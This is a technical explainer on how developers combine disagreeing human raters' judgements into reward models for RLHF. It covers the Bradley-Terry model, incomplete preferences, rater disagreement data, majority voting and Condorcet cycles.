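# Combining several human raters in reward modelling: ranking only where they agree, or forcing a complete ranking

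## How several people's judgements become one reward

Reward modelling is a way of training AI systems, especially language models, on human judgement. Developers ask people to compare or score an AI system's outputs, fit a function called the reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the AI system further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model gives every output one number, it puts all outputs in a single ranking, although the raters do not always agree on one.

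When raters disagree, developers can rank one output above another only where everyone agrees, and leave the contested pairs unranked. Alternatively, they can force a complete ranking by majority vote, by averaging scores, or by pooling everyone's judgements in one set of training data. The standard practice is to force a ranking, largely as a by-product of how developers fit the reward model.

### From raters to a trained model

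The technique exists because people can often recognise a good output without being able to write down what makes it good. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different language model. Which poem is better is not a matter of fact, unlike who is president of the United States, but a reader can still pick one. The whole procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on choices of this kind.

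A language model that can already follow instructions writes two or more responses to a prompt, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far. Raters, the people who judge outputs for training, then compare or score the responses. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the data are typically comparisons of two responses, and developers often break longer rankings into pairs. The developers fit a reward model to these data, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

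Several raters often judge the same pair of responses, and their answers have to be combined into one label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for a public dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. The team discarded a pair if any rater found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest together. If those differed by more than 2, it dropped the pair; otherwise it averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. The team published the pairs that rounded to zero but did not train reward models on them.

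Suppose three raters give a pair −2 and two give it 2. Under these rules, the three matching scores are kept, the other two are discarded as outliers, and the final label is −2, the same as if all five raters had chosen −2.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards and choices hang together. The one that dominates current practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

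P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is the reward of response y. The sign ≻ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If the reward of y is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

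The developers then look for the rewards that best fit the recorded choices. They do this by minimising the logistic loss:

L(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))))

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, which is usually a large neural network. In each comparison, y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. It adds 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 lower. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss.

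The formula does not record which rater made which choice. Suppose three raters choose y and two choose y′, and all five choices go into the loss. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which puts the reward for y about 0.41 above the reward for y′. The difference would be the same if all five raters had the same mild preference for y and each chose it 60 per cent of the time. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

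Even a single rater can produce such noise for different reasons. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish a person who cannot tell two options apart because the options are too close in value from a person who judges by several standards and finds each option better by a different one. If forced to choose, both people may give answers that change from one occasion to the next, and these changes look the same in the data.

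The last step is the further training. Its usual objective is to choose the policy π, meaning the language model's distribution over responses, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from π_base, its distribution before this training. A larger β weakens the penalty. In the idealised case where training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr).

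That exponential can magnify a narrow majority among raters. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write y and y′, and raters prefer y by 3 to 2, which gives y a reward lead of 0.41. With β = 1, the new model also favours y by 3 to 2. With β = 10, it favours y by about 58 to 1, so the opinions of two raters in five have almost no effect on what it writes. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors too small to notice in the reward model can become large in the policy.

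### A vote with no fixed list of candidates

Combining raters' judgements resembles an election in some respects. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat raters as the voters, responses as the candidates, and the reward model as the voting rule. One important difference is that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In reward modelling, each rater sees a tiny sample of the possible responses, few raters see any given response, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged.

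Dai and Fleisig therefore split the task into generalising from the judgements to new responses and deciding how to aggregate judgements that conflict. They observe that research had dealt almost exclusively with generalising. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score still reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developers sampled the pairs, how they modelled the labels and which loss they chose.

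### Complete and incomplete orderings

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has exact terms for which comparisons a ranking can leave undecided. All of them are defined using the relation "at least as good as". Response A is better than response B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A.

A relation is transitive if, whenever y is at least as good as y′ and y′ is at least as good as y″, y is also at least as good as y″. A rater with transitive preferences who puts a clear explanation above a vague one, and the vague one above a wrong one, also puts the clear one above the wrong one.

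A complete ordering is transitive and also ranks every pair of responses, so either one is better or the two are tied. Marks out of ten give a complete ordering. If three essays get 9, 7 and 7, the first ranks above the other two, which are tied.

An incomplete ordering is transitive too, but it may leave some pairs unranked. Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which a person values each option by two standards and ranks one above another only if it does better on both. An option scoring (9.47, 3.05) ranks above one scoring (7.25, 1.79). Compared with one scoring (9.1, 8.88), it does better on the first standard but worse on the second, so that pair stays unranked. Such gaps are often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a person who must choose one of five objects and doesn't need to rank the other four because she knows which she likes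 best.

When a rater judges neither of two responses better, the rater may be indifferent between them or find them incomparable, and the two are easy to confuse. Indifference means that each response is at least as good as the other, as may well be the case for a rater comparing two answers that differ only in writing "10" or "ten". Incomparability means that neither is at least as good as the other. A rater may find a frank reply to a bereaved person incomparable with a gentle one.

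A small improvement distinguishes answers that are equally good from answers a rater cannot rank. If two answers are equally good, correcting a spelling mistake in one makes it the better answer. But a rater who cannot rank the frank reply against the gentle one may still be unable to after a spelling mistake in the frank reply is corrected.

### Why one number per response ranks everything

A reward model with a single output cannot represent two responses as incomparable. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and this relation is transitive, so ranking responses by reward always produces a complete ordering, whatever data went into the rewards. Conversely, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that any total ordering of a finite set has a utility function that reproduces it.

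If the raters' shared judgement is incomplete, fitting one reward to it removes the incompleteness unless the developers take steps to preserve it. For example, they could train several reward functions and rank one response above another only if all of them do. Leaving the contested pairs out of the training data is not enough, since the finished model will still give both responses a number. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) states that training on preferences is reliable only if there is always a preference between any two options.

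### Five raters and four responses

A small example makes the choice concrete. A user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. Response A gives the figure directly. Response B gives the same figure with caveats about alcohol and liver disease. Response C is a worse version of B, with the caveats badly explained, and D is worse again. Five raters rank the four responses:

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
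|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | D | A |

Raters 1, 2 and 3 want a plain answer. Raters 4 and 5 think a bare figure is dangerous and prefer even clumsy caveats to none. Each rater has a complete and transitive ranking, and none has made a mistake. All five rank B above C and C above D. Every pair that includes A is contested, with the raters split three to two.

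All five raters agree on the order of B, C and D, so their rewards should fall in that order. That leaves seven places for A's reward: above B, between B and C, between C and D, below D, or level with one of the three. Each place contradicts at least two raters. Treating the contested pairs as ties does not help either. If A ties with B because the raters are split, it must also tie with C, where the split is the same. B and C would then have equal rewards, although all five raters prefer B.

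The group's ranking depends on the method. Majority labels keep only the response that most raters chose in each pair. They put A first because it wins all three of its contests. Pooled labels keep every rater's judgement as a separate training example. They put B first because its unanimous wins over C and D outweigh its narrow loss to A. The unanimity ordering ranks one response above another only if every rater does. It places B above C and C above D but leaves A unranked against all three, so no response ranks above A or B.

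That last result fits a distinction the economist Amartya Sen draws in *Reason and Justice*, a revised version of his 2016 lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy. An alternative is maximal if no other available alternative is better, and optimal only if it is at least as good as every other. Under the unanimity ordering, A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen holds that reasoning can properly stop there, and he rejects the belief that it remains unfinished until someone has found a best option.

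There is a case for calling A best, because more raters prefer A in a comparison with any single rival. There is also a case for B, because nobody ranks it lower than second, whereas two raters rank A last. A third answer is that the raters' judgements do not rank either above the other, because the five do not all agree on which is better. The dispute is over which of these answers developers should teach a reward model.

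## Collecting judgements and telling error from disagreement

The five raters in the painkiller example know what they prefer and report it without mistakes. Real raters can misread answers, hurry, or have no view, so their labels can conflict for those reasons as well as from real disagreement. How well developers can tell these causes apart depends first on which labels they let raters choose.

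### Answer formats

Suppose a sixth rater wants an answer to be both direct and safe, and cannot rank A, the bare figure, against B, the figure with caveats. What developers learn about her depends on the format they use to collect judgements.

| Format | What developers learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response she picked | How strongly she prefers it, or whether she prefers it at all |
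| Choice with a tie option | Which response she picked, or that she picked neither | Whether "neither" means equal, incomparable or unsure |
| Graded preference | Which response she picked and by how much | What the middle grade means |
| Separate scores | How good she finds each response on a fixed scale | Whether she can rank the two |
| Choice with a "cannot compare" option | That she cannot rank the two | Why she cannot |

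When a rater without a firm opinion is forced to choose, her label looks exactly like one from a rater who has a firm opinion. If there is a tie option, she will probably use it, but so will a rater who sees two nearly identical answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the midpoint of a graded scale as the answer of a rater who finds two responses roughly equal or is unsure which is better, so a midpoint answer doesn't separate ties from uncertainty either. Grades do record how strong a preference is, but developers don't always use that information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Llama 3 language model team collected four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", then merged the top two for training and discarded every pair with a lower grade.

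Raters may also differ over what a grade means. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. That makes labels easier to compare, but raters would have to predict what other people prefer. Rater 4, who thinks the bare figure is dangerous, would have to estimate how many people agree with her, and her label would no longer show her own ranking of A and B.

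Scoring each response separately can show that both are poor, which a comparison between them cannot. But scores always produce a complete ordering, so the sixth rater cannot leave A and B unranked.

Only the explicit "cannot compare" option gives incomparability its own label, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that raters should have this option. But a rater may also choose it when two responses are merely too close for her to tell apart.

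### The small-improvement test

Developers can turn the example of the corrected spelling mistake into a test with three comparisons.

1. The rater compares A with B and prefers neither.
2. Developers make A+, a slightly better version of A, and check that the rater prefers A+ to A.
3. The rater compares A+ with B.

If a rater found A and B equally good, then by transitivity they would prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. A rater who still has no preference between A+ and B therefore did not find A and B equal. The sixth rater would still have no preference if the bare figure were presented more tidily, because it would still have no caveats.

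The test can mislead when a rater fails to notice small differences. Suppose she has one standard, on which A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.8, and she cannot detect a difference of 1 or less, so she has no preference between them. An improved A+ worth 1.5 is noticeably better than A but only 0.7 better than B, so she has no preference between A+ and B either. The test would suggest that she finds A and B incomparable, although B is better on the only standard she uses.

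Improving each response in turn removes this problem. If two responses are merely too close to tell apart, one of them is at least as good as the other, and a noticeable improvement to that one puts it clearly ahead. In the example, adding 1.5 to B gives it a lead of 2.3 over A. If the rater cannot choose after either improvement, her answers cannot be explained by the responses being too close.

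### How a consistent rater comes to look noisy

Most datasets contain no such test, and raters usually have to pick a response. Benavoli and colleagues work out what the labels look like when a rater who judges by two criteria must choose between responses she cannot rank.

Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the values of a response on two criteria, say directness and caution. Let d₁ be the lead of response y over response y′ on the first criterion and d₂ its lead on the second. A negative lead means that y is behind. When the rater has to choose, she gives the first criterion a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second a weight of 1 − w. She picks y if the weighted lead, w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂, is positive.

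Her two criteria never change, but the weight varies a little from one choice to the next. Benavoli and colleagues draw it from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with average t and a strength s that controls how tightly the weights cluster around t. For large s, the weights have a standard deviation of about τ, where τ² = t(1 − t)/s. The weighted lead therefore has an average of t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂. Its standard deviation is τ·|d₁ − d₂|, because changing the weight matters more when the two leads are further apart. The probability that she picks y is then approximately

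P(y ≻ y′) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] )

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is S-shaped like the logistic function and equals one half at zero. The numerator is the average lead of y, and the denominator measures how much that lead varies with the weights.

If t = 0.5 and s = 25, then τ = 0.1. If y is ahead by 2 on directness and behind by 1.8 on caution, its average lead is 0.1 and the lead's standard deviation is 0.38, so the rater picks y about 60 per cent of the time. If y is instead ahead by 0.1 on both criteria, its lead is 0.1 whatever the weights, and she picks y every time.

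Standard noise models, including Bradley-Terry, assume the same amount of noise for every pair, so a rater should often reverse their choice only when two responses have similar overall value. In this formula, the noise varies by pair and is greatest when one response is much better on one criterion and much worse on the other. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to this rater's choices would give y the same reward lead as fitting it to the choices of five raters who consistently split three to two in favour of y.

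The result assumes a particular way of choosing, which has some support. Benavoli and colleagues cite research in which people first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then choose among these by a secondary, partly random rule. The lemma shows that forced choices can make incomparability look like noise, but not how often raters face incomparable pairs. It therefore does not establish the broader claim by Benavoli and colleagues that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because raters cannot declare two answers incomparable.

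### Should raters have to choose?

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that we can never tell from choices alone which ones were hard. The same record of choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday could come from someone who simply prefers Lisbon, someone who found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or someone who found the choice hard at first and formed a preference by thinking about it.

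Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" option would help much. Raters would need conceptual training to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and developers could hardly train a whole population. A small panel of trained experts could make these distinctions but would not represent the public.

The small-improvement test partly answers this objection, because raters need no concept of incomparability. They only have to say which response is better, if either is. But the test does not distinguish incomparability from uncertainty. A rater who doesn't know whether the warning about liver disease is correct may also still prefer neither response after a typing error in one of them is corrected.

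The reasons for forcing a choice are mainly practical. The standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't handle ties, so developers often discard them. Forcing a choice makes every comparison a usable label. It also prevents raters from choosing a tie to avoid a difficult comparison.

However, developers can keep the ties. Liu and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response. In their experiments, including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model when the number of training pairs was held constant. This supports allowing ties, but their method assumes that every tie means the rater judged the responses equal, which is wrong for the sixth rater.

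Forcing a choice also does not recover the judgements of raters who click "tie" to avoid reading, unless having to choose makes them read more carefully. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters who read both responses prefer y, and three raters in ten do not read them. If those three click "tie", and a tie counts as half a vote, y's average share of the vote is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent. If they have to choose and do so at random, y's expected share is still 71 per cent, but their evasion is harder to see.

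### How often raters disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. Both datasets consist mainly of requests from real users.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair, could declare a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response individually, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as significant. They analysed 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including those the original release left out because of high disagreement.

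A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Agreement was also low by the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Zhang and colleagues used a version that penalises large differences most heavily, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two datasets differ in format, raters and prompts, so HelpSteer2's higher value does not show that scoring responses separately produces more agreement than comparing them.

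To find out why raters disagreed, the team studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
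| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Kind of refusal | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
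| Errors | Mistakes that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Three authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes. Kappa for identical sets of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed fairly well, though far from perfectly. With samples this small, a difference of a few points between two causes means little.

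Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, with factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influencing over 75 per cent of cases. Their coding shows that raters had something reasonable to disagree about in most diverging pairs. But the coders were explaining other people's judgements after the fact. In one of their examples, one answer has 356 words and the other 53, so length is a plausible reason for a split. The difference in length would be just as visible, though, if the raters had no settled view and would have answered differently the next day.

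### Labels without a stable preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels do not reflect any preference. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

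Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. The team found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like slips, such as failing to notice that the model had only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

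These cases prove that some labels are unstable, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the team selected them for their differing scores. The team started from 136 inconsistencies in PRISM, but only 65 of those involve identical responses. In the others, one person gave different scores to different responses, which a perfectly consistent rater might do.

A rater's scores can change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who gives a polite greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may prefer it to a rude one on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and see instability mainly in abstract or value-laden judgements.

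Their abstract reports a much larger effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, removing the less consistent raters reportedly reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. To study such reversals, the team repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 out of 100. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The appendix with these counts gives no total from which to calculate the 18.6 per cent. Some reversals may also come from changing the pool of raters rather than from removing noise, since keeping only the less consistent raters reversed verdicts too.

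The measure of consistency is also a problem because it does not use repeated questions. It divides the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A careful rater who scores mild prompts about self-harm low and dangerous ones high will vary a lot within the theme and may count as inconsistent. The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

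### Sorting error from disagreement

Developers can estimate how much of the conflict in their data is error by starting with facts they can check. If response A had given the wrong maximum dose, they could point this out to the raters who preferred A and ask them to choose again. Raters who had missed the mistake would probably switch. Some disagreement would remain, because two raters can both notice a minor error in an otherwise better answer and weigh it differently.

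The next step is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats in a job of 10,000 judgements add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

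Asking raters to judge the same pair twice separates firm disagreement from inconsistent answers, which look identical in the usual training data. If three of the five raters firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B, all five will repeat their first answer. If instead each rater picks A 60 per cent of the time, each has a 52 per cent chance (0.6² + 0.4²) of repeating their first answer, and the chance that all five do so is about 4 per cent.

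When a rater changes her answer, the kind of pair helps explain why. Reversals suggest carelessness if one response is plainly worse, and indifference or a difference too small to notice if the two are nearly identical. If she reverses mainly on pairs where each response is much better than the other in some respect, her answers fit the pattern that Benavoli and colleagues derived, and developers can use the small-improvement test on those pairs.

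Even when raters' answers are stable, a split may reflect either a general difference between raters or something specific to one prompt. To tell which, developers can give the same raters several related questions. Suppose the five also judge answers about sleeping pills, and again split three to two. If the sides formed by chance, raters 4 and 5 would be the minority one time in ten. They would be the minority on three such questions in a row only one time in a thousand, so repeatedly seeing the same split would be good evidence that the two raters share a standard.

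Raters who judge consistently may still disagree only because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their reading with perfect consistency, so repeating the comparisons won't reveal the difference. Developers have to ask raters how they understood the criterion, or clarify it and collect the judgements again. If raters 4 and 5 still put B above A once everyone reads "helpful" in the same way, the raters disagree about how to answer the user, and collecting more labels would only measure that disagreement more precisely.

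## Forcing a ranking by majority vote

Suppose developers have checked the facts, clarified the instructions and repeated the questions, and raters 4 and 5 still put the bare figure last. They still need a label for each pair that includes A, and the simplest way to get it is to count votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent language model projects turn split judgements into a single label by majority vote and treat the size of the majority as noise.

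### From votes to rewards

For each pair, developers count how many raters chose each response. They keep one training example, in which the more popular response is the chosen one, and discard the votes against it. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote therefore produce the same label. The developers then fit a Bradley-Terry model to these labels as usual. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, write the loss for one prompt as

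L(r) = −Σ 1[P(y ≻ y′) > ½] · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the share of raters who prefer y to y′. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if that share is above one half and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every pair in both orders.

If every pair has a majority label and each response can receive any reward, this loss ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of rivals a response beats by majority. The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward no longer lowers the loss, which gives for every response y

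Copeland(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)), summed over all rivals y′

The right-hand side is the expected number of contests y wins under the model. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides extends the sum to include y itself. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with more majority wins must have a higher reward.

In the painkiller example, the scores are as follows.

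| Response | Rivals it beats by majority | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D, each by 3–2 | 3 |
| B | C and D, each by 5–0 | 2 |
| C | D, by 5–0 | 1 |
| D | None | 0 |

This is the same ranking that raters 1, 2 and 3 gave. Raters 4 and 5 don't affect it, since the labels would be the same if they had agreed with the other three.

The equation has no exact solution in this example, because A's expected wins can approach 3 but never reach it, so training can always lower the loss by moving the rewards further apart. In practice, developers stop training at some point or penalise large rewards. If they add a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each reward, the order stays the same and A, B, C and D receive about 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29. The model then gives A an 83 per cent chance of being preferred to B, although the raters split 3–2 on that pair, and B an 81 per cent chance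 of being preferred to C, although the raters were unanimous.

Majority labels have some attractive guarantees. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if raters give complete rankings, a response that beats every rival by majority (a Condorcet winner, such as A) always ranks first. A response that every rater prefers to another also always ranks above it. Keeping all the votes instead ranks responses by Borda score, which lacks the first guarantee, since it puts B first.

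These proofs assume that developers can set each response's reward separately. A real reward model computes rewards from the text, so changing one reward changes others. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work by Ge and colleagues on rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. With majority labels, such a model may fail to rank one response above another even when every rater prefers it.

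### When the majority is likely to be right

The case for majority voting is strongest when a pair has one correct answer. Suppose two responses give different maximum doses and only one dose is right. If each rater picks the right one with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that most of an odd number n of raters are right is

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

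where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. If five raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. With twenty-five such raters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. This is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If p is above one half, adding raters brings the majority ever closer to certainty. If p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority ever more likely to be wrong.

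Majority voting works much better when raters' errors are independent. Suppose raters are right 80 per cent of the time on four pairs in five, but only 30 per cent of the time on the fifth, where the wrong answer is fluent and confident. The average rater is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority of five is now right 79 per cent of the time, and twenty-five raters raise this only to about 80 per cent. More votes correct individual slips, but they also make the majority more likely to be wrong on pairs that most raters are likely to misjudge.

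### When the majority is only the larger group

The same arithmetic applies if p is the share of people with a particular taste. Suppose 60 per cent of the population want plain answers and 40 per cent want caveats. If five raters drawn at random judge each pair, the plain answer gets the majority label in about 68 per cent of pairs. With twenty-five raters, it gets the label in about 85 per cent. Adding raters makes each label more likely to match the larger group's taste, but it also makes the dataset overstate that group's share of the population.

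The exaggeration carries over to the rewards. If the reward model sees many similar pairs and cannot tell them apart, it fits the share of labels on each side. A 68 per cent share gives the plain answer a reward lead of 0.77 and an 85 per cent share gives it 1.71, compared with 0.41 for the true share of 60 per cent. In the earlier example of further training with β = 10, the lead of 0.41 became odds of 58 to 1, while the lead of 0.77 from five-rater majorities becomes odds of about 2,100 to 1.

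Whether majority voting helps therefore depends on why the raters disagree. If the hand coding by Zhang and colleagues is roughly right, errors contribute to less than a quarter of disagreements, so the jury theorem supports majority labels for only a minority of contested pairs. For the rest, the vote measures the relative size of two groups with different tastes. When raters split 3–2 over taste, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model would be more balanced if it produced the majority's choice 60 per cent of the time and the other response 40 per cent, rather than only the majority's choice.

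### One rater or an even number

Many datasets have only one rater per pair, because a second would double the cost of labelling. Xiao and colleagues argue that having a single rater helps explain why RLHF works well. With one judgement per pair, the vote is always unanimous, so ordinary training already ranks responses by Copeland score and puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

But the theorem guarantees only that the model will follow the recorded labels, and with one rater per pair those labels often won't match what most of the raters prefer. If each pair in the painkiller example goes to one of the five raters at random, A wins all three of its contests only 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). B beats A 40 per cent of the time and then comes first alone. In the remaining cases, two or three responses tie for first place.

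A majority vote can also tie when the number of raters is even. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of pairs, so the experts' "majority" depends on how developers break ties for about half the data. The measured disagreement between the crowdworkers' verdicts and the experts' ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

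### Majorities that form a cycle

Majority votes may not produce a ranking, even with an odd number of careful raters. Suppose three raters rank three responses as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y. Raters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and raters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the three 2–1 majorities go round in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

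A reward function that matched these majorities would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which would make r(X) greater than itself. Bradley-Terry training finds the closest fit, which gives all three responses the same reward because each has a Copeland score of 1. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair. Training the language model on this reward leaves the three responses in the same proportions as before, so the raters' votes don't affect which of the three it produces. Some other methods deliberately draw at random from the cycle instead.

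Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a reward function can put every majority comparison in the right order if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, one response beats all the others and gets the highest reward, one of the remaining responses beats the rest and gets the next highest, and so on. The result concerns only the order of the rewards, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another one does not help when there is a cycle. Arrow's theorem, a broader result about the limits of voting rules, concerns the same difficulty.

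Developers can find out whether there are cycles by checking only groups of three responses. In a longer cycle, the vote between any two responses that are not neighbours creates a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three. But if X beats Y and Y beats Z, and nobody compares Z with X, the data look like a clean ranking with X on top. Datasets with only one pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle.

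### How likely cycles are

With three responses there are six possible rankings. Liu, Long and colleagues randomly drew the share of raters holding each ranking, with every mix of shares equally likely, and about 6 per cent of the mixes produced a cycle. The figure is similar for three raters who each pick a ranking at random, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle.

With more responses, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain under the same assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with at least three raters and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For three raters, a bound of this form follows from dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, so the chance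 that none is cyclic falls exponentially as the number of responses grows. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43 per cent with 30 responses and more than 99 per cent with 300.

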